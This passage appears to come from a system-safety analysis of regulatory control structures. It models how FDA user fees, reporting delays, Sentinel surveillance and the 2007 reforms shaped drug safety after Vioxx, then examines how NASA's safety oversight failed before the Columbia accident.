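A minimal equation shows why such delays matter. Let $x$ be the number of prescriptions above the level that the drug's benefits justify. Marketing makes this excess grow at a rate $g$, and news of harm reduces it with strength $b$ after a delay $\tau$:

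$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x(t) - b\,x(t-\tau)$$

Until the first news arrives, the excess grows as $e^{gt}$. If marketing doubles it every six months and the news takes two years, the excess grows sixteenfold before anything slows it. A stronger reaction afterwards may not help, because the excess never settles once $g\tau$ exceeds 1, however large $b$ is. In this example $g\tau$ is about 2.8. The equation ignores the ceiling on a real market, but getting the news sooner can still matter more than reacting to it more strongly.

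The fuller version of the model adds sales visits, journal advertisements, education programs for doctors, and television advertising that prompts patients to ask for a drug. It also adds conditions the balancing loop depends on, such as how often doctors report side effects and how clear the link to the drug is. Marketing can raise prescriptions and also weaken this loop by keeping from doctors the information that should lead them to prescribe less. *The Hidden Lesson of the Vioxx Fiasco* (Steinzor and Clune, 2005), a paper for the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, describes how Merck told its sales staff to avoid discussing the VIGOR trial with doctors and to rely instead on a pamphlet based on short trials from before the drug's approval. The pamphlet claimed that patients on Vioxx were 11 times less likely to die than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs.

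### What a stronger warning or a recall would cost

In the recall model, a company that has spent heavily on developing, testing and marketing a drug expects to earn money from it for as long as the patent lasts. These expected earnings give the company a reason to resist recalls and stronger warnings and to seek approval for new uses. Each success raises expected earnings further, creating a reinforcing loop. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation push the other way, but Leveson and colleagues note that these pressures must overcome a lot of inertia.

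The dispute over the Vioxx label fits this part of the model. The FDA could not write the label itself and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. According to Steinzor and Clune, the agency wanted the heart risk under "Warnings", Merck wanted it under "Precautions", and Merck spent about six months resisting the FDA's proposals. Merck evidently did not share Kweder's view that the distinction made little difference; one of its executives later testified that the company had forecast a $500 million drop in sales if the risk appeared under "Warnings".

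In the model, the FDA's surveillance office presses for a recall or a stronger label when evidence against a drug comes in. The Office of New Drugs may press to keep the drug on sale, because a recall suggests that the office was wrong to approve it. Doctors, patient groups and the company may also want the drug to stay on sale, especially if there is no good replacement. The surveillance office can only advise, so its pressure has to overcome this opposition before the drug is recalled or its label is strengthened.

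Leveson and colleagues also argue that the Office of New Drugs depends on industry fees, so it must keep enough profitable drugs on the market to preserve its funding. This is the most disputable arrow in the diagram. Congress sets targets for total fee revenue, so losing one drug need not shrink the office's budget much. However, the fee law can create pressure in other ways.

### How the user-fee law works

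In the 1980s drug companies and patients, particularly people with AIDS, complained that the FDA took too long to approve new medicines. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to meet review-time targets. The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of the drug safety study that the FDA commissioned after the Vioxx withdrawal, lists these targets. The FDA was to complete 90 percent of priority reviews within six months and 90 percent of standard reviews within twelve. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the standard target fell to ten months. The FDA also took on deadlines for its dealings with companies, such as sending them meeting minutes within 30 days.

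The companies wanted their fees to speed up reviews, so the law set two conditions. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, and it had to keep spending as much of its ordinary government funding on reviews as it did when the law passed. Government funding did not keep up with the agency's costs, so the FDA met the second condition by cutting other work, including the monitoring of drugs already on sale. These cuts did not require any official to favor the industry. Steinzor and Clune report that reviews of new drugs took 53 percent of the drug center's budget in 1992 and 74 percent in 2002, when the surveillance office received 6 percent.

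The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, a chapter from the same study, shows a similar imbalance in staffing. Between 1996 and 2004, fee-funded full-time positions in new drug review rose from 600 to 1,320, while the surveillance office's staff grew from 52 to 90. The 2002 renewal of the fee program first allowed the FDA to spend some fee money on safety after approval, but only during a drug's first two or three years on the market.

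The fees also let the industry put pressure on the FDA, because Congress has to renew the fee law every five years. If the agency kept missing its targets, companies would push for changes at the next negotiation. If they turned against the fees and Congress did not make up the money, reviewers would lose their jobs. Some FDA staff told the committee behind the study that they worried about this, while others said the source of their salaries had no effect on their daily work. Managers tended to defend the targets as goals that any responsible agency should have. Even the industry's trade association was uneasy about how the arrangement looked. The committee was most troubled by the restrictions on how the FDA could spend the money, and did not object to targets in principle.

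### Checking the models

The experts who reviewed the control structure also reviewed these models. An analyst can also run such models to compare the results with historical data or test how sensitive they are to particular assumptions. Leveson and colleagues did this for the parts where they had data or could judge whether the results were reasonable. They could not do it for the models as a whole because some of the data did not exist, and much of the rest was proprietary and stayed secret due to the Vioxx litigation. They therefore used the models only qualitatively.

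The models can therefore show that fees discourage a recall and fear of lawsuits encourages one, but not which effect is stronger.

### What the models implied for the 2007 reforms

The Institute of Medicine made 25 recommendations in its study. It asked Congress for substantially more staff and money for the FDA, preferably from general taxation. If industry fees were unavoidable, the committee wanted Congress to greatly loosen the restrictions on their use. It also suggested other funding sources, such as a ten-cent tax on every prescription, which would raise more than $100 million a year. It recommended safety goals for the FDA's drug center, a six-year term for the FDA commissioner to steady the agency's leadership, and a government-industry partnership to plan large safety studies.

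Congress adopted most of the recommendations through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Another of the new powers allowed the FDA to require companies to carry out studies after approval. Congress's own auditors had also supported this power, as Carpenter (2006) noted in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*. Leveson and colleagues added the changes to their models and traced the effects. Although they wrote some years after the law passed, they reasoned mainly from the models rather than from the law's results.

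| Change in 2007 | Expected benefit | Expected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Better databases for finding side effects | News of harm reaches the FDA and doctors sooner | The FDA may lack the staff to analyze the data |
| More power over labels, advertising and safety studies | The FDA can act faster and counter marketing | The surveillance office still cannot act on its own |
| About a tenth of user fees goes to safety after approval | More staff and more studies | The surveillance office comes to depend on industry money |
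| Fewer exemptions for advisers with financial ties to industry | Less biased advice | Qualified experts without such ties are hard to find |

They expected most of the changes to work as intended. Better databases would shorten the delay in the balancing loop, but they could not detect a side effect before it occurs.

Leveson and colleagues worried most about the third row of the table. The surveillance office was one of the few sources of pressure inside the FDA for recalling a drug. If industry fees paid for its work, its managers might feel that their budget depended on the companies too, which could cancel out the benefit of the extra staff. Leveson and colleagues therefore preferred general taxation, as the Institute had. But the realistic alternative to fees may have been no new money, and an office too small to find side effects cannot press for recalls either.

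Even with the fees, they doubted that the FDA would have enough money. The law gave the agency more side effect reports to review, more advertising to monitor and safety plans for new drugs to approve. It set aside $25 million a year for active surveillance, while the Institute had estimated that a single large safety trial might cost $150 million over several years. Overworked staff might neglect some of these duties and find it harder to resist pressure from companies.

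Congress also left out the six-year term for the commissioner and did nothing else to reduce turnover among senior officials. Leveson and colleagues thought that without stable leadership, few people would press the agency to keep its safety promises. Neither Congress nor the Institute addressed how much certainty the FDA should require before recalling a drug, one of Graham's main complaints. Nearly all the changes applied to the FDA, although the prescribing model suggests that much of the pressure reaches patients through their doctors.

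### Evidence on fees, speed and safety

The recall model predicts that fees make the FDA reluctant to withdraw drugs, but researchers have mostly tested whether the deadlines attached to the fees led the FDA to approve more dangerous drugs.

Counting drug withdrawals does little to show whether industry fees weakened safety oversight. The Institute of Medicine cites government figures that put the withdrawal rate at 4.39 percent in 1985–1988, 1.56 percent in 1993–1996 and 5.34 percent in 1997–2000. The rate rose sharply between the last two periods, under the fee law, but ended less than one percentage point above its 1985–1988 level. There were only 15 withdrawals from 1985 to 2000. The count is also ambiguous, because if fees do discourage recalls, dangerous drugs will stay on sale and the withdrawal rate will be lower.

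Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before their review deadlines with other drugs. They reasoned that hurried reviewers might leave doubts unresolved. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reports in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later received the FDA's most serious "black box" warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so the four or five warnings that Carpenter admitted missing were a substantial omission.

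In the original study, drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than those that got additional time, according to KFF Health News. This is evidence against the explanation that difficult drugs bunch up at the deadline simply because they take longest to review. If that were the reason, drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline should have done at least as badly. Survey answers from the FDA's own staff are also consistent with haste. In the health department's survey of the drug center, 40 percent of respondents who had been at the agency for at least five years thought the review process had become worse at allowing thorough scientific review, mostly for lack of time.

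Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, separated the effect of review speed from that of industry fees. She studied serious adverse reactions to drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, controlling for how widely people used each drug, how novel it was and how long Americans had waited for it after its launch abroad. Faster reviews were associated with a larger number of serious reactions. Once she accounted for speed, the fees showed little association with harm. These results support the concern about deadlines, but not the idea that companies were buying lenient approvals. Olson did not test what happens when the FDA considers a recall.

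Faster approval also gives patients useful drugs sooner. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the earlier access due to the fee law was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound, because they had attributed every such withdrawal to the law and assumed that the drugs had helped nobody.

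The bound is less extreme in how it counts deaths, because it relies on the FDA's adverse event reports, which miss most heart attacks that a drug causes. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), used those reports to count 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. At an average of 16.2 years of life lost per death, that is about 22,000 life-years. If the Kaiser study implies 8,000 to 11,000 deaths, the loss from Vioxx alone is roughly 130,000 to 180,000 life-years. Graham's higher range of 26,000 to 55,600 deaths gives 420,000 to 900,000 life-years, well above the estimated benefit of the fee law.

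These totals still include every Vioxx death as an effect of the fee law, although the FDA might have approved the drug without it. The agency approved Vioxx in May 1999, six months after Merck applied, exactly the target for a priority drug. A standard ten-month review would have ended in September, three months before the VIGOR results. A 33-month review, the average in 1991, would have lasted until August 2001, and the FDA would have seen those results before deciding. The deadline may therefore help to explain why Vioxx went on sale before anyone knew the VIGOR results, but it cannot explain the slow response afterwards, because the fee law set no comparable target for acting on the dangers of a drug already on the market.

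## Feedback after approval: what the drug surveillance reforms changed

The Institute of Medicine warned that the fee law's deadlines might lead FDA staff to prioritize drug reviews over monitoring drugs already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 set a deadline for one kind of safety action, changing a label. Its drug safety title also let the FDA require companies to carry out studies (Racoosin, 2025). In STAMP's terms, Congress gave the controller, the FDA, more feedback and stronger control actions.

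### What delay costs

Suppose that the number of people taking a drug rises by 50,000 a month, and that the drug causes one extra serious harm per 1,000 patient-years of use. (One person taking the drug for one year is a patient-year.) If use grows by $g$ people per year, then $gt$ people are taking the drug after $t$ years. With $r$ extra harms per patient-year, the total by the time $T$ when the FDA acts is

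$$H = \int_0^T r\,g\,t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,g\,T^2.$$

Here $g$ is 600,000 and $r$ is 0.001, so $H = 300\,T^2$.

| Months until the FDA acts | People taking the drug | Patient-years so far | Extra harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 24 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 3,000,000 | 7,500,000 | 7,500 |

If use grows steadily, harm rises with the square of the delay. An extra month of delay adds about 50 harms after one year and about 250 after five. If use levels off, harm grows only in proportion to time after that. The formula also assumes that the FDA's action ends the harm at once, which a weak label change may not do.

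Real delays are nearer the bottom of the table than the top. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, the agency later issued a safety communication or its most serious "boxed" warning, or the drug left the market for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years, which in the invented example would mean about 5,300 harms. The study includes drugs approved before and after the 2007 Act, so the figure doesn't show whether the Act made the FDA faster.

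### Reports that depend on volunteers

The oldest source of feedback is the spontaneous report. A company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients usually don't have to report side effects, so most of the information depends on someone choosing to do so. In September 2012 the FDA moved these reports into a new database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS).

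Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports with the number of reactions researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. The studies varied widely, and the American rate may differ. If doctors report 6 percent of the invented drug's harms and the FDA needs 20 reports to become suspicious, about 330 people must be harmed first, however fast the drug sells. Reaching that number takes a little over a year. If doctors reported every harm, the FDA would have its 20 reports in about three months.

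If the FDA then deliberates for two more years, about 2,500 more people are harmed, over seven times as many as before it became suspicious. Better reporting does not shorten those two years. Twenty reports would also be enough to raise suspicion only for an unusual injury, not for heart attacks like those on Vioxx.

As passed, the Act required the FDA to screen the database every two weeks and publish a list of possible dangers every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that the agency is evaluating a signal for each drug on this list and has not concluded that the drug causes the harm. The agency may then require a new label or gather more data.

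In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is to combine seven databases covering products from drugs to tobacco. According to the FDA announcement, the old databases took in about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run. The agency expects to save $120 million over five years, about two thirds of what the old databases would have cost to run over that period. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outside researchers can see them up to three months sooner.

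The change speeds up publication, but the main loss of information happens earlier, when a doctor sees a harm and doesn't report it. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change the rules for submitting reports, at least for medical devices. For vaccines, the government does plan to change doctors' incentives. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a program, led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine skeptic, that would reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects. Payment should produce more reports, but each report records only a suspicion, so researchers would still have to compare vaccinated people with others to learn whether the vaccine was responsible.

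### Searching insurance records

The FDA built Sentinel to make such comparisons, because the 2007 Act required it to monitor the records of at least 100 million patients. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, they each run the same analysis on their own data and send back the results. A patient's heart attack appears in these data even if no one treating the patient suspects the drug, because the hospital bills for the treatment.

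Suppose the invented drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 10 to 11 per 1,000 patient-years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an analyst needs roughly 165,000 patient-years of data from users and the same amount from comparable people who don't take the drug. A database that covers three in ten users would have enough data after about 16 months, when the drug would have harmed about 550 people. The actual delay would be longer, because bills take time to arrive and the analysis takes time. But spontaneous reports might never reveal a risk of this kind.

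At a user-fee negotiation with industry on 4 December 2025, FDA officials counted 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016, according to the minutes published in the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). They credited the system with contributing to 12 label changes, 4 safety communications, 1 withdrawal and 2 decisions to lift special restrictions on a drug, as well as to advisory meetings, drug reviews and 46 other surveillance activities. That is about 1.5 label changes per 100 analyses.

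That percentage makes Sentinel look less useful than it is, since one safety study can require several analyses. Of 87 completed studies in the FDA's public reports for 2016 to 2024, 10 (11.5 percent) informed a label change. Another 27 led the agency to decide that no action was needed. These results matter too, because a false alarm can keep patients from a drug that would help them. Outsiders cannot check all of this, since the FDA redacted 23 further studies. The Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the system, produced the official assessment of its performance, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), with the FDA's collaboration.

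Between 2016 and 2024 the FDA considered 579 safety concerns and judged Sentinel insufficient for 333 of them, more than half. Sentinel did worst on concerns that reviewers had raised before approval. It was insufficient for 165 of 187 such concerns between 2016 and 2021. FDA officials told the industry on 10 December 2025 that the usual causes were gaps in methods and the limits of insurance claims. A claim records that a hospital treated somebody for a heart attack, but it may not include smoking history or blood test results. The FDA has linked claims to electronic health records for more than 25 million people to fill in some of these details.

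Sentinel would probably have been well suited to studying whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, since heart attacks usually lead to hospital bills. It might have given the FDA a reason to order a randomized trial, though it could not have replaced one.

### Studies that companies must carry out

Before 2007, the FDA often relied on a company's promise, made when its drug was approved, to do a further study. Critics cited by the Institute of Medicine said that the agency failed to follow up. The Act allows the FDA to require a study of a serious risk, but only after it finds that spontaneous reports and Sentinel's main analysis system, Active Risk Identification and Analysis, are not sufficient. To require a clinical trial, the agency must also find that a study without randomization would not be enough.

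This order gives companies an interest in Sentinel's success, because the FDA cannot make a company pay for a study if it finds Sentinel sufficient. At the December 2025 meetings, industry negotiators said they expected more such findings as Sentinel matured, and asked the FDA to be more open about how it reached them. They may be right that Sentinel can often provide answers sooner. In 2014 Citeline's *FDA's Sentinel Likely To Outpace Traditional Post-Market Studies* described a Sentinel pilot study of heart attack and stroke risk from the bladder drug Myrbetriq. The pilot was due to finish before the manufacturer's own study. But a company also saves money if the FDA accepts insurance data for a question that needs a trial.

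Required studies are slow to finish. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, tracked more than 600 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed only a little more than half of them and had not started about a fifth. A study can be late without being neglected, since it can be hard to find enough patients with a rare condition.

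The FDA can fine a company that breaks a study requirement up to $250,000 at first and up to $10 million if the violation continues, which is about what Vioxx earned Merck every day and a half in 2003. The agency can also declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. That would put strong pressure on the company, but it would also take the drug away from patients who need it, so the FDA has good reason not to threaten it over a late report.

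### Ninety days to change a label

For a label change, the Act gives the company 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides have 30 days to discuss it, unless the agency extends the talks. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. Without an extension, the process takes up to 90 days, whereas the new Vioxx label came 22 months after Merck delivered the VIGOR results.

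The Act would have removed only part of those 22 months. Merck resisted the FDA's proposals for about six months, which the new procedure might have cut to three. The FDA's review and an advisory committee meeting took up most of the remaining 16 months or so. The 90 days begin when the FDA notifies the company that the label should change, so they do not limit how long the agency takes to decide. Leveson and colleagues expected the new power to help, but they pointed out that companies normally changed a label when the FDA asked and that speed also mattered.

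When a warning is not enough, the Act lets the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety plan that can range from a leaflet for patients to strict conditions on who may prescribe or receive the drug. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has one of the strictest plans. A pharmacy may not dispense it to a patient who could become pregnant unless she has had a negative pregnancy test. The FDA here controls the drug's use through doctors and pharmacists rather than relying on them to read the label.

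The company must assess whether its plan is working, normally after 18 months, three years and seven years. The health department's inspector general (2013) examined 49 of these assessments in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety*. Only 7 of the 49 plans met all their goals, and almost half of the assessments lacked information the FDA had requested. Leveson and colleagues had noted that the FDA was struggling to carry out such plans without the cooperation of everyone involved. The inspector general's results support this, although a plan that misses one of its goals may still prevent some harm.

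### Prolia, from approval to boxed warning

Prolia (denosumab), Amgen's injection for osteoporosis, can lower blood calcium, and a severe drop can cause seizures, dangerous heart rhythms and death. The FDA knew about this risk when it approved the drug in June 2010. The first label recommended monitoring calcium in patients with severe kidney disease, including those on dialysis.

More than twelve years later, interim results from an Amgen safety study suggested that the danger to patients with advanced kidney disease was greater than the agency had thought. FDA scientists began their own study using Medicare records, and its preliminary results showed a substantial risk for people on dialysis. On 22 November 2022 the agency announced that it was investigating.

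In the FDA study *Severe Hypocalcemia With Denosumab Among Older Female Dialysis-Dependent Patients*, Bird and colleagues (2024) compared 1,523 women on dialysis who started Prolia (denosumab) with 1,281 who started older osteoporosis pills, adjusting for differences between the groups. Within twelve weeks, 41 percent of the women on Prolia had severely low calcium, compared with 2 percent of the others. The FDA added a boxed warning to Prolia on 19 January 2024, the day the study came out.

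The women were not randomized, so differences between them that the records missed could explain some of that gap, but hardly all 39 percentage points. The FDA's process model had been right about which patients were at risk but badly wrong about how many of them the drug would harm. The agency learned the size of the risk only thirteen years after approval because dialysis patients were a small share of Prolia's users, so harm to them barely changed the average across all users. The boxed warning came fourteen months after the public notice, but doctors could act on the notice in the meantime.

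### Approval before the benefit is certain

For some drugs, the FDA still has to find out after approval whether they work. Under accelerated approval, it can let a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, the inspector general (2022) counted 278 accelerated approvals, 104 of which had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, the planned completion date had passed. A company can sell its drug while the trial continues and may lose the approval when the trial ends, so it has little reason to hurry.

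Even after a trial found no benefit, the FDA could take years to withdraw a drug's approval. The agency approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, and in 2019 a trial found that it did not help. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, held a hearing two years later and withdrew it in April 2023.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, when patients may be easier to recruit because they cannot yet get the drug elsewhere. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and failing to pursue it with due diligence is illegal. Congress also shortened the procedure for withdrawing approval, which had slowed the Makena decision.

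The FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, a little over seven months later. That was much faster than with Makena. But the manufacturer had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021, so the faster procedure protected few if any American patients. The FDA has not yet used the procedure against a company determined to keep a profitable drug on sale.

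### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

Leveson and colleagues worried that fees for safety work would make the surveillance office depend on the industry. The negotiations over Sentinel's future illustrate this dependence. At a meeting on 20 November 2025, the FDA confirmed that it was asking for money to maintain Sentinel but not to improve it. Three weeks later the companies asked for wider access to its data and quarterly meetings about it. They also asked how much of its funding came from fees and how much from taxes, because they thought fees should add to government funding and not replace it. The FDA replied that past spending was a poor guide to future costs and referred them to its forthcoming request for contract proposals. It had already told them how many Sentinel staff each of its centers had, but declined to give details by project.

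According to the FDA's summary, the agreement that the two sides eventually proposed provides for technical meetings twice a year and simpler annual reporting. Companies were bargaining over the terms of a system that checks their own products, though none of this shows them interfering with a safety finding. Some of their requests were reasonable, since a company that can see how the FDA reached a result can point out mistakes in it.

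The same agreement supports a redesign called Sentinel 3.0. The FDA wants to move the records onto one central platform and have its own staff analyze them, and it suggested using some fee money to fund ten positions that would replace contractors. This would give the agency more knowledge of the data, but it would also make the surveillance system more vulnerable to the FDA's staffing problems.

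Until then, the agency is paying to keep the existing system running. In March 2026 it gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a temporary contract without competition. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) valued the contract at about $23.5 million to $31.6 million, and HigherGov lists its length as 18 months. That is at most about $21 million a year, less than the $25 million a year that Congress set aside for active surveillance in 2007, even before adjusting for inflation. However, the contract does not cover all of the FDA's surveillance spending.

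Leveson and colleagues also doubted that the FDA would have enough staff. In their detailed model of the agency, each approval adds to the number of drugs the surveillance office must monitor, so an office that stays the same size can monitor a shrinking share of them effectively. In 2025 the FDA lost staff through layoffs and early retirement. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The FDA minutes also record companies' worry that some of the agency's negotiators were planning around the current shortage instead of the staffing that fees had already funded.

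Congress's 2007 reforms did not address turnover in the FDA's leadership, which has continued. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, after little more than a year. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, and the health department chose Sara Brenner to replace him (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House had withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination for permanent commissioner two weeks earlier (McCrear, 2026, *Sara Brenner Takes Over as Acting FDA Commissioner as Overton Exits*).

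The next commissioner will have little time to settle how the FDA pays for drug surveillance. The agency's authority to collect drug fees expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The temporary Sentinel contract runs out at about the same time.

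## NASA's safety staff depended on the program they oversaw

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off its external fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch on 16 January and damaged the front edge of the left wing. NASA, the US space agency, both operated the shuttle and oversaw its safety. Its shuttle safety staff worked for the same agency as the managers they were supposed to check, and they got most of their money from the program those managers ran. The FDA's reviewers also depend partly on fees from drug companies, but they don't work for those companies.

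The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organization as much weight as the foam among the causes of the accident. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld rely heavily on that report in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* and ask how a once-strong safety program became ineffective.

### Who controlled the shuttle

At the top, the White House and Congress set NASA's goals and budget. In the decade before the accident, the shuttle's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, although the shuttle was aging and NASA gave up none of its major programs. One level down, at NASA headquarters, the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance wrote safety policy and signed the certificate that cleared each flight. Below headquarters, the Space Shuttle Program was responsible for schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers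 of those requirements.

NASA's Johnson center in Houston managed missions in flight, its Marshall center in Alabama was responsible for the fuel tank, and its Kennedy center in Florida prepared and launched the shuttle. Each center had its own safety staff. Contractors did much of the work. United Space Alliance ran operations and had Boeing analyze hazards, while Lockheed Martin built the tank. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created the independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, but the panel inspected infrequently and could only advise.

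The structure had a clear safety constraint to enforce. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew.

### Safety as a service that managers bought

NASA programs bought safety work from the centers' safety offices, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got. The shuttle program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. The Board thought that cost and schedule could unintentionally influence safety discussions. Safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses, and the people they had to challenge in meetings almost always knew more than they did.

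One official at Johnson held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters. He advised the program manager on safety and also led a pre-launch safety review on behalf of headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own work. A control diagram would show several bodies checking one another, even though the same man filled these roles.

In 1996 NASA began to hand shuttle operations to United Space Alliance under a single contract. NASA moved from direct inspection ("oversight") to following the contractor's work through reviews and metrics ("insight"). It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half and lost many of the engineers who could have judged what the contractor told it. United Space Alliance delegated hazard analysis to Boeing, and by 2001 the program no longer required Boeing to analyze the shuttle as a whole. Boeing analyzed the parts separately, which can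 easily miss a hazard such as foam from the tank hitting the wing.

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how the program gradually took over a panel that was meant to review its hazards. When NASA set up the panel in 1981, its chair and members came from the safety organizations. The program first asked to send advisers, who after a few years became members and then leaders. By 2000 the program office ran the panel, supplied its chair and had more representatives on it than the safety engineers did. The panel could review only "out-of-family" problems, those outside NASA's previous experience. Foam loss counted as "in-family", so the panel did not review it. Under NASA's definitions, the program could itself approve a problem as in-family, which gave it some control over which problems its overseers reviewed.

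The program also controlled waivers, so the managers who could have reopened one also had a launch schedule to meet. NASA tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers because nobody could redesign or replace the part. Any experimental vehicle will need some waivers, but NASA had left more than 36 percent of them (over 1,160) unreviewed for ten years, much as Ontario's environment ministry had not reviewed its old approvals for wells.

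### How foam strikes came to look safe

After Columbia's first flight in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protect the orbiter from heat. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle for launch if they had known how much debris the external fuel tank would shed. NASA kept flying the shuttle. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, and repairing the damage became routine maintenance.

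Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joins the orbiter. The Board found that this ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell. When NASA noticed such a loss, it normally declared an in-flight anomaly, which required staff to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. After the first loss, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause. After a loss in 1992, one office closed the anomaly as an "accepted risk", while a second office decided that the same loss was not a safety issue.

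In October 2002 a piece of foam about the size of a large brick broke off a ramp on the shuttle's external tank and hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, but the program's managers refused, for the first time after a known loss of foam from this ramp. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by 5 December, after the next launch, and later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well. The shuttle was due to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had issued screensavers that counted down to the date.

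NASA knew of four foam losses from the ramp before Columbia's last launch, none of which had harmed a crew. Four safe flights are weak evidence that such losses are harmless. If each loss had a one-in-three chance of destroying the orbiter, all four flights would still end safely about one time in five, since $(2/3)^4 \approx 0.20$. NASA had seen far more strikes by small pieces, but it could not infer from them what a large piece would do to the front edge of the wing, and it had never tested that. In STAMP's terms, managers took the feedback from each flight as support for a process model that was wrong.

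### The pictures that nobody took

The next day, film of the launch showed the foam strike. According to Spaceflight Now, shuttle manager Wayne Hale phoned program manager Ron Dittemore and Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team. Engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out how badly the foam had damaged the orbiter. The film was too poor for them to tell, so they wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit.

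The team's formal channel was the Mission Evaluation Room, an engineering office that reported to Ham's Mission Management Team. The team's own position was unclear. According to a NASA (2011) case study, standing procedures called for a "Tiger Team", which has defined roles and responsibilities, but managers never gave the team that status.

Efforts to get pictures reached NASA's managers in at least three ways:

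| Who acted | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at Kennedy | Directly to the Defense Department | Program managers cancelled the request |
| The Debris Assessment Team | Through Johnson's engineering directorate | Managers told the team to show a "mandatory need" |
| An Air Force surveillance agency, offering help | To NASA headquarters | A top official declined |

The first two rows come from the Board, and the third from The New York Times (2003). When program managers cancelled the Kennedy request, they apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used the proper channels. NASA also promised it would not happen again. Nobody told the Debris Assessment Team what would count as a mandatory need. The pictures themselves would have been the best proof that the wing was damaged.

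Ham told reporters that she never received a formal request for pictures and that her team never discussed one in its meetings (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). This is consistent with the Board's account, since neither group of engineers had gone through her team. But it is a poor defense of the system, because the engineers needed the pictures whichever office they asked.

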